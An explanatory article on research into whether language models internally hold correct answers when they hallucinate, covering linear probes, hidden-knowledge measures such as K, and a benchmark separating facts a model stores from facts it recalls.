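# Whether Language Models Already Hold the Correct Answer When They Hallucinate

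## What it means for a model to contain an answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, generates text by continuing the text it is given. Its parameters, billions of numbers set by training on a very large body of writing, store what it has learned. When a user asks a factual question, the model nearly always produces a fluent response, but sometimes the response is false. Researchers call this a hallucination, though some use the word for every error a model makes. They disagree about what causes hallucinations, and in particular about whether the model already contained the correct answer.

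*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this example: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" It was Oasis. Suppose a model answers "Blur". It may never have learned the fact, because the training text mentioned it too rarely or not at all, and so produced a plausible British band instead. Or it may have learned the fact but failed to recall it. Models can often answer where Oasis first played and still fail when asked which band first played at the club. Or the model's internal computation may have arrived at Oasis, but the last step favored Blur. The wrong answer alone does not show which of these happened.

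### From the question to the word

The model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, write out what layer $\ell$ does to them:

$$u^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = u^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(u^{(\ell)}\big)$$

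The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens. The second step (MLP, a small neural network) works on each position separately. The result, $h^{(\ell)}$, is the hidden state at that layer and position. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a hidden state is a running sum of the layers' contributions.

The hidden state at the last token of the question matters most. Attention only looks backwards, so this is the position with access to the whole question, and the model produces its next token from here. The last step is the readout. It compares the final hidden state $h$, after a rescaling, with a fixed vector $W_U[v]$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the match between the two is that token's score, or logit:

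$$z_v = \langle h, W_U[v] \rangle$$

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In an invented example where each name is a single token, the logits are 12 for Blur, 11 for Oasis and 10 for Suede, and everything else scores far lower. The probabilities are then about 67, 24 and 9 percent. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the model answers Blur every time. If it samples from the probabilities instead, it answers Oasis about one time in four. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

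### Stored, decodable, expressed

Oasis might be in four places: the parameters, which are the same for every question; the hidden states, which exist only for this run; the output probabilities; and the text.

A fact is stored (some papers say "encoded") if the model's parameters hold it, and the usual evidence is that the model produces the fact under at least one suitable prompt. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually clear case in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, a definition of "unilateralism", and it answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When they added that the word begins with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. In 20 new samples without that hint, it never gave the correct word.

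Picking the right option from a list is weaker evidence that a model contains the answer. Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word in a four-option test with a decoy that fitted the definition but was not a correct answer. Models chose the decoy in 27.6 to 41.2 percent of cases, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Models therefore get some multiple-choice questions right by matching options to the question, without any stored knowledge of the answer.

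An answer is decodable if a particular reader can recover it from the hidden states of one particular run, so a claim that an answer is decodable must name the reader. Ding and Zhang gave eight models short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes/no questions about cause and effect. A simple classifier that read the hidden states recovered the answer the story supports with an accuracy of at least 0.969 on every model, while the models' own yes/no answers scored between 0.350 and 0.525. The researchers also sent intermediate hidden states straight through the model's own readout, as if they came from the last layer, and accuracy was only 0.500 to 0.583. So the answer was decodable by the classifier, but barely or not at all by the readout. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) also tie their claims to specific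 readers. They use three, and they take a positive result to show that the answer is decodable by that reader, not that the model believes or knows it.

An answer is expressed if it appears in the output the user sees.

None of these implies the others. The smoking answer is decodable without being stored, since the model works it out from a story in the prompt. The Oasis fact could be stored, but the model might not retrieve it when asked the Boardwalk question, and then the hidden states of that run would hold no trace of it. A lucky guess is expressed without ever having been stored. The output probabilities are a middle case. With Oasis at 24 percent, greedy decoding never expresses it, but anyone can find it without looking at hidden states.

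### How a probe works

The classifier in that experiment is a probe. Most probes in this literature are linear, which means they multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight, add up the results and squash the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ change during training. The language model itself stays frozen.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, use the standard method. They ask a model many questions, such as the capital of Connecticut, and mark each reply 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. They record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, fit the probe to predict the mark, pick the best layer on a validation set, and then test on held-out questions. The choice of token matters a lot. For one model on trivia questions, a probe on the last token of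 the reply reached an AUC of 0.71, while a probe on the tokens of the answer itself ("Hartford") reached 0.85.

AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give an example small enough to check by hand. They asked Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW also has an engine called the B58.

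| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Probability ranks Volvo above every wrong answer except BMW and ranks Volvo Buses above none of them, so it orders three of the eight pairs correctly and scores 0.375. The probe orders all eight correctly and scores 1, although it gives no candidate a score as high as 0.5. A yes/no test with the cut-off at 0.5 would therefore reject all six candidates, including both right answers. Because a ranking measure ignores the cut-off, it is useful for finding out whether information is there, but it can overstate how well a probe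 would work when deployed.

### What a good probe score shows

A probe is trained, so it might learn the task itself rather than use information already in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can do well only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

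A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the control shows that the larger one could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing. This is a large part of why later work prefers linear probes.

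Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that assigning a random label to each word suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend the method to properties of whole sentences. Whether an answer is correct is closer to a property of a sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that control accuracy drops substantially when the probe reads a model with random weights, so it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe's capacity.

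Current studies design their controls around the specific shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether a probe merely recognises where in a text a state came from. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat those trained on the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 in AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, two mid-sized open models.

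Even when a probe passes such a control, a good score shows only that the model's hidden states correlate with the property, not that the model uses the property to produce its output. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's training doesn't depend on how the model uses its hidden states. Belinkov describes two experiments that illustrate the problem. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it couldn't help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's hidden states and found that this sometimes did little harm to the model's performance, even when a probe could easily read the property. To show that a model uses a property, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see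 whether the output changes.

### Detecting an error and holding the answer

A model may be able to tell that its answer is wrong without holding the right one. People discussing hallucination often conflate the two.

Go back to the Boardwalk question and the answer "Blur". Suppose a probe gives these scores to four candidates (again invented):

| Candidate | Probe score |
|---|---|
| Happy Mondays | 0.55 |
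| Oasis | 0.40 |
| Blur | 0.08 |
| Suede | 0.07 |

The probe correctly flags Blur as wrong, but replacing Blur with the top-scoring candidate would give Happy Mondays, a second hallucination. A model could produce this result if it had learned only that the Boardwalk was in Manchester and that Blur and Suede are London bands. It could then rule out those two candidates but would have no basis for choosing between the two Manchester bands.

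A probe can detect errors with even less than that. It might give 0.08 to all four names because the model tends to fail on questions like this, and it would still correctly flag Blur as wrong. Over a large set of questions, such a probe can reach a respectable AUC, because AUC is usually computed over all the questions together and the probe separates the easy ones from the hard ones. But it would be useless for choosing between answers to the same question, which is why Gekhman and colleagues compute their ranking score within each question.

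They also see the danger in how researchers collect training data. When the examples come from a model's ordinary replies, most of the right answers are to questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones are to questions it does not, so the probe may learn to recognise known questions. To avoid this, they trained on questions the model answers correctly by greedy decoding, and got a wrong answer to the same question by sampling with extra randomness until one appeared. They did not test whether the problem arose in their own data. A result from Orgad and colleagues suggests that it can. On the trivia questions where a probe on the answer tokens scored 0.85, a probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76. Some of that score may reflect the answer the model was about to give, but much of it could reflect how hard the question is.

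The number of possible answers matters as well. On a yes/no question, knowing that "yes" is wrong is the same as knowing the right answer. The result from Ding and Zhang is of this kind, and it does not carry over to questions with hundreds of possible answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a harder test. On trials where the model had output the wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer picked the correct value out of roughly fifty with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. The probe could not have reached that accuracy if the layer encoded only that the output was wrong.

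### Four positions, and why the choice matters

Some researchers, including Orgad and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues, hold that a model's hidden states often rank the right answer above the wrong ones more reliably than its output probabilities do. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. Calderon and colleagues hold that the strongest models store most of the facts, and that many errors are failures to recall them for the question asked. A third position is that internal readings show something other than a hidden answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines a case in which the output scores still contain the correct verdict, but a constant bias towards "yes" obscures it. The fourth position is that the model lacks the knowledge and guesses. Ruscio and Thompson cite theoretical work by Kalai and Vempala, who argue that a model with well-calibrated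 probabilities must hallucinate at some rate on rare facts.

Each position implies a different repair. If the right answer is in the hidden states but is not selected at the readout, a developer can try to change how the model selects its output, for instance by raising the selection margin, which is the logit of the right token minus that of its strongest rival. If the fact is stored but not recalled, Calderon and colleagues suggest further training after the main run and letting the model write intermediate text before it answers. If the problem is a constant tilt, a better-placed threshold is enough. If the model never learned that Oasis played at the Boardwalk, adjusting selection, recall or thresholds will not supply that fact. A developer has to add it through more training data or a search tool, or train the model to say that it does not know.

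## The case that models hold answers they do not give

The most detailed evidence that models hold answers they do not give comes from Orgad and colleagues and from Gekhman and colleagues. Both groups built on earlier papers that found signs that models internally distinguish true statements from false ones, but did not show a model holding one answer and giving another.

### Earlier evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Anthropic's models could judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability it gave to (A) P(True). When their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave one of its answers a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely than average to be correct.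 On short-answer questions, the judgments improved when the prompt also listed several sampled answers for comparison. These results show that a model can produce a wrong answer and then recognise it as wrong, but they don't show that anything is hidden, because P(True) is itself an output probability.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. The predictor reached an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. After training on trivia alone, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. They adjusted the whole model during this training, so the result does not show what its hidden states contained beforehand. They acknowledge that the predictor may partly have learned which questions are hard in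 general.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in the hidden states without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, turns each yes/no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". A linear probe reads the hidden state of each and gives it a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training minimises

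$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The second penalises the probe when both probabilities are near 0.5. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula does not use the correct answer.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, corrected for their bias towards one option, and 83.7 percent for a probe with access to labels. In the test most relevant to hidden answers, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the method's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model seems to have still held the correct answers when its output got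 worse, although the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since the researchers note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the output.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains a deeper problem with the method. It removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the word "Yes" or "No", and then finds the next most prominent one. That difference may be truth, or it may be some other feature.

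In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labeled statements to train a classifier that estimates, from a model's hidden states, the probability that a statement is true, whether the model is reading the statement or generating it. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth so that it could not rely on facts about one topic. The classifier judged one statement at a time, so it could flag a false statement but not pick out the right answer. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts the method to multiple-choice questions by scoring each of four options and picking the one with the highest score.

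### Where in the reply the signal is

Orgad and colleagues released their paper in October 2024 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. They count every model error as a hallucination. They studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. Their ten datasets include trivia, film casts, arithmetic, and sentences with an ambiguous pronoun.

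Earlier probes usually read the hidden state at the end of the question or reply. Orgad and colleagues read it at the tokens of the answer itself, which they define as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. They use a language model to find these tokens in replies to open-ended questions.

On trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe reached its AUC of 0.85 at these tokens, while the best score computed from logits reached 0.75. The same logit score reached only 0.63 when computed over the whole reply, so more than half of its gap to the probe came from using the whole reply instead of these tokens.

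### Choosing among thirty answers

To test whether a probe can find the right answer as well as detect a wrong one, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. In their example, Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", which is correct, once, and the probe chose "Blaenavon".

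They also sorted the questions by the pattern of the 30 answers. The gains on TriviaQA were large for some patterns:

| Pattern of answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct | Greedy decoding | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct, with some errors | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| One wrong answer dominates, correct one appears | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| A correct and a wrong answer compete | 32% | 50% | 78% |
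| More than ten different answers, correct one appears | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |

Orgad and colleagues report that using a probe to pick the model's answer brings gains of 30 to 40 points in some cases. But a developer couldn't apply the probe only where it helps, because identifying those questions requires knowing the correct answer. Where the model is mostly right, the probe picks the wrong answer more often than a majority vote does. Over all questions, the probe beats the vote by four points.

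The results also differ between base and instruct models, a pattern the paper reports in its detailed results but does not discuss. These are the figures for TriviaQA:

| Model | Best output score (AUC) | Probe on last answer token (AUC) | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.85 | 0.84 | 65% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.75 | 0.85 | 67% | 71% |
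| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.82 | 0.82 | 68% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 71% | 73% |

In the base models, the output probabilities detect errors on trivia as well as the probe does, and the probe's choice of answer is no better than a majority vote. The probe has an advantage on this task only in the instruct versions. It does about equally well in both, so the output is less informative in the instruct versions. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' hypothesis that training after the main run concentrates probability on one answer and leaves very little for other plausible answers, including correct ones. However, this evidence comes from only two pairs of models, and the pattern doesn't hold on the pronoun sentences, where the probe is far ahead in the base models too.

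### What the probes could not do

If models had one general representation of truth, a probe trained to detect errors in trivia should also detect errors in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the researchers also counted a reversed signal as a success, so their measure could not fall below 0.5. The probes' AUCs were little higher than those of a logit score that needs no training. Probes transferred better than logits mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one.

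Consistent errors on trivia were also hard to predict. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise, from the greedy answer alone, which pattern the 30 samples would follow. Across the four models, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.90 for questions that draw many different answers, but between 0.59 and 0.67 for questions where the model repeats one wrong answer at least half the time. A probe can therefore detect uncertainty much more easily than confident mistakes, which users are least likely to catch.

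The probe also can't select a correct answer that is missing from the 30 samples. In that case, the experiment can't distinguish a model that lacks the answer from one that holds it but never generates it.

### A measure of hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues designed their study around that case. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible but incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be any method of scoring an answer. Then

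$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{I}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. $K_q$ is the share of pairs that the method puts in the right order. $K$ is the average of $K_q$ over different phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 if $K$ is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single pair in the wrong order brings it to zero.

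The score can come from the model's output or from its internal computation. Gekhman and colleagues tested three output ("external") scores:

- the probability of producing the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens;
- the same probability corrected for length, by taking the $n$-th root;
- P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues.

The internal score is the output of a linear probe on the model's hidden state after the model processes the question and a candidate answer. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than any external score does, and the difference is statistically significant.

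They asked about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. For each question they took one greedy answer and sampled another 1,000. The true answer was missing for 64 percent of questions, and in those cases they added it. Another language model marked every answer as right or wrong.

The probe had a higher $K$ than the best external score for every model and every kind of fact. The average relative difference was 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B, 48 percent for Mistral 7B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. If the best external $K$ were 0.50, a 57 percent difference would mean an internal $K$ of about 0.79. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5 percent.

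P(True) was the best external score throughout, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. When asked, Llama can confirm much of what it fails to produce. Such knowledge isn't hidden under this definition, although a user who saw only Llama's first answer would miss it.

### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

The Volvo B58 question, which the researchers asked Gemma, shows how the four scores differ. For each of the eight pairs, "yes" means that the score is higher for the correct answer.

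| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Probability | Corrected for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | BMW | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW Group | no | no | tie | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW engines | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses | Stellantis | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo | BMW | no | no | no | yes |
| Volvo | BMW Group | yes | no | no | yes |
| Volvo | BMW engines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
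| Volvo | Stellantis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The correction for length gets one pair wrong. It raises "Volvo" from 0.012 to 0.110 and "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, which puts "BMW Group" slightly ahead. This happens because a higher root raises a small number more.

"Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" have the same P(True) score, 0.980. This tie counts as a failure because the formula requires the correct answer to score strictly higher. "BMW" scores 0.941 and "Volvo" scores 0.926. When asked, Gemma would accept all four answers, two of which are wrong.

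On the stricter measure, $K^*$ is 1 for the probe and 0 for the other three scores. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, so the researchers had to add it.

### Answers that never come out

Gekhman and colleagues found that all 1,000 samples were wrong for 56 percent of questions. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2 percent when they count only questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 0.01. They describe these as facts the model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

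The 9 percent is the most striking number in the paper, but it should be compared with the 56 percent. In roughly five out of six cases where every sample was wrong, the probe also failed to put the true answer first. The model may not know those facts, or it may know them in a form that a linear probe misses. Because of the second possibility, Gekhman and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

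They also measured how often each way of choosing an answer gets it right, averaged over the three smaller models:

| How the answer is chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 32.0% |
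| Perfect chooser among the samples | 44.3% |

An average gap of 40 percent in $K$ thus yields a gain of 2.5 points over greedy decoding, and that gain requires 1,000 samples per question. Adding the true answer raises accuracy to 32.0 percent, but only someone who already knows the answer can add it. The perfect chooser's 44.3 percent doesn't measure knowledge, since a model can hit on the right name by luck in 1,000 attempts.

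The gain is also smallest where the gap in $K$ is largest. Gemma has a gap of 57 percent, but the probe improves its accuracy by only one point, from 22.7 to 23.7 percent. Llama has a gap of 14 percent and gains 3.3 points. This is partly because a method needs to rank every wording of the correct answer highly to get a high $K$, but needs only one correct wording at the top to choose the right answer. Suppose there are two correct answers and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. A method that ranks one correct answer first and the other last orders three of the pairs correctly and chooses a correct answer. A method that ranks a wrong answer first and both correct ones next orders four pairs correctly but chooses a wrong answer. A high $K$ therefore shows that information about the answer is present, but not that a developer can use it to get better answers.

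### Did the probe learn the facts itself?

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, so it might have learned facts from them. To guard against this, they made sure that no person, company or work appeared in both the training and test questions. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, without the model's hidden states. If the training data contained facts that helped with the test questions, these classifiers should have done better than chance. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the classifiers scored between 49.1 and 50.9 percent, while the probe scored 64.0 percent.

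The probe could also have learned to recognise likely answers instead of true ones, because its correct training examples were greedy answers, which are usually more probable than the sampled incorrect ones. But that would have made the main finding less likely, since a probe that preferred probable answers would rank a true answer near the bottom if it never appeared in 1,000 samples. In the 9 percent of cases, the probe ranked such an answer at the top.

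These controls make it unlikely that the probe supplied the facts. The comparison is still uneven, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores were not trained. The definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three. A classifier trained on the model's logits might have narrowed the gap, and later researchers have tested this possibility.

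### Does adding the true answer bias the result?

Adding the true answer when it is missing from the 1,000 samples biases the comparison between the probe and the score based on the probability of producing the answer. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples nearly always has a low probability, so the probability score has almost no chance of ranking it first. As expected, adding the true answer never improved $K^*$ for this score, while it improved $K^*$ for the probe in every setting. P(True) is a fairer comparison because a model can judge an answer to be true without being likely to produce it. The probe also had a higher $K$ than P(True), although the margin was small for Llama.

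Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer because they could not have tested the question without it. Without the added answer, the probe still achieves 23.7 percent, as the table shows, which is higher than any other method of choosing among the samples except the perfect chooser.

Marking errors could also distort the results, especially for $K^*$, where one mislabelled answer can turn a 1 into a 0. The researchers checked 1,080 of the marking model's decisions by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99 percent. Most of those decisions were easy, because wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The accuracy of the model's "correct" labels is more informative, and it ranged from 91 to 100 percent, depending on the kind of fact.

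### Why only four kinds of fact?

Gekhman and colleagues started with 24 kinds of question and looked for those with a single clear answer that is hard to guess. There are only about 200 capital cities, so a model can sometimes name the right one by luck. A question about where something is located can be answered with a city, a region or a country, which makes marking unreliable. Five kinds met both criteria, but the researchers dropped questions about people's children because these overlap with questions about marriage.

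The selection makes each result easier to trust but narrows what the results cover. All four kinds of fact link one named thing to another, and the models answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly, so most of the facts were obscure to them. The study did not test for errors in reasoning or in long texts. The probe was also trained and tested on the same four kinds of fact. It might not work as well on others, since Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer poorly between tasks.

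### Recognising is not producing

Someone who can't remember an actor's name may recognise it at once in a list. Gekhman and colleagues make a similar comparison to the "tip of the tongue" state and to the distinction psychologists draw between understanding a word and producing it. They accept that their measure tests recognition, but argue that the test is demanding because the probe has to rank the correct answer above wrong answers that are plausible to the model, which is much harder than judging single statements.

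The probe's perfect ranking is a good reason to think the model has stored something about the fact, but it leaves open what happened when the model gave the wrong answer. To score "Volvo Buses", the researchers added those words to the input after the question and read the resulting hidden state, which could therefore reflect whether the name fitted the question. When the model was about to answer "BMW", its input contained only the question. The ranking shows that the correct answer can be decoded when it is in the input, but not that "Volvo Buses" was anywhere in the hidden states before the model answered "BMW". The model may have retrieved the name and failed to output it, or it may never have retrieved the name.

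The study can't separate these two explanations, partly because it used only one phrasing of each question to save computation, although the definition of $K$ calls for an average over many. Another phrasing might have led the model to produce the answer. The prompts also told the models to return only the answer, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning first would have led them to the correct one.

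## The case that facts are stored but not recalled

In work presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Calderon and colleagues ask models about the same fact in several ways, with and without thinking (intermediate text that a model writes before its answer). They look only at what the models write, not at hidden states, so they can test closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. They conclude that the strongest models store nearly all the facts in the test, and that most of the remaining errors are failures of recall.

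### When a fact counts as stored and when it counts as known

In this study, a fact links two things that a Wikipedia article mentions one after the other. In the Oasis example, the band comes first and the Boardwalk club second. A direct question asks for the second ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and a reverse question asks for the first ("Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?").

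A model writes eight responses to each question $q$, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks them. With $c_q$ correct and $i_q$ incorrect responses, the grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

The grade excludes partly correct answers and refusals, so three correct responses, one incorrect response and four refusals give 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5.

A fact $f$ counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two tasks in $E_f$. In both, the model sees the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words. In one task, the model continues the text. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished last sentence, because models trained as assistants often continue a text plausibly without stating the fact. Thinking is off in both tasks so the model can't work out the answer step by step.

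A fact counts as known if the model passes all four of another set of questions, $Q_f$, which come without the article's text. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in everyday language. In symbols:

$$\text{stored: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

Here is how the Oasis fact might fare, with invented marks:

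| Task | Right answer | Correct responses | Grade | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | the Boardwalk | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | yes |
| Question after the article's text | the Boardwalk | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | no |
| Direct, article's wording | the Boardwalk | 8 of 8 | 1.0 | yes |
| Direct, everyday wording | the Boardwalk | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | yes |
| Reverse, article's wording | Oasis | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | yes |
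| Reverse, everyday wording | Oasis | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | no |

The fact counts as stored because the model passes one of two tests, but it counts as not known because the model fails one of four questions, even though 25 of its 32 responses to those questions are correct. If thinking doesn't raise the last grade above 0.5, the fact counts as a recall failure.

### How the two rules affect the count

Calderon and colleagues deliberately set a looser test for storing a fact than for knowing it. Producing a fact once, in any context, is good evidence that the model stores it, but a model that really knows a fact should answer correctly however the question is asked. Both rules are reasonable, but together they widen the gap between "stored" and "known".

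Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of passing any task, and the tasks are independent. If a fact counts as "stored" when the model passes at least one of two tasks, and as "known" only when it answers all four questions correctly, then 96 percent of facts are stored and 41 percent are known. That is a gap of 55 points, even though the model is equally good at every task. If "stored" instead required both tasks and "known" required only one correct answer out of four, 64 percent of facts would be stored and 99.8 percent known. Real grades for the same fact tend to be correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't change its direction.

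Without thinking, GPT-5 fails the four-question test on about 35 percent of the facts it stores. It fails the two direct questions, which follow the article's direction, on 17 percent and the two reverse questions on 26 percent. Asking only direct questions would therefore reveal about half as many failures as the full test.

The threshold of 0.5 matters less. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other thresholds, and even at 0.99, where a single wrong response fails a task, the strongest models stored nearly all the facts. Recall failures made up a larger share of the errors at stricter thresholds.

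### WikiProfile and the five profiles

The WikiProfile benchmark began with 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out facts that would be hard to guess from the preceding text and wrote questions about them. The researchers checked the questions with Google Search and discarded any fact with a question that was ambiguous or had several answers. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two storage tasks, the four open questions, and a multiple-choice version of each open question. Thirteen models, all from Google or OpenAI, answered every question with and without thinking, for a total of about 4.5 million responses. GPT-5 marked a sample of 4,160 responses that Gemini had also marked, and the two agreed 98.2 percent of the time.

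Each fact gets one of five profiles for each model:

- Encoding failure: neither stored nor known.
- Recall failure: stored, but not known even with thinking.
- Direct recall: stored, and known without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: stored, but known only with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: not stored, but known with thinking, perhaps because the model worked it out from other facts.

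These are the percentages for seven of the models:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
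| Gemma3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

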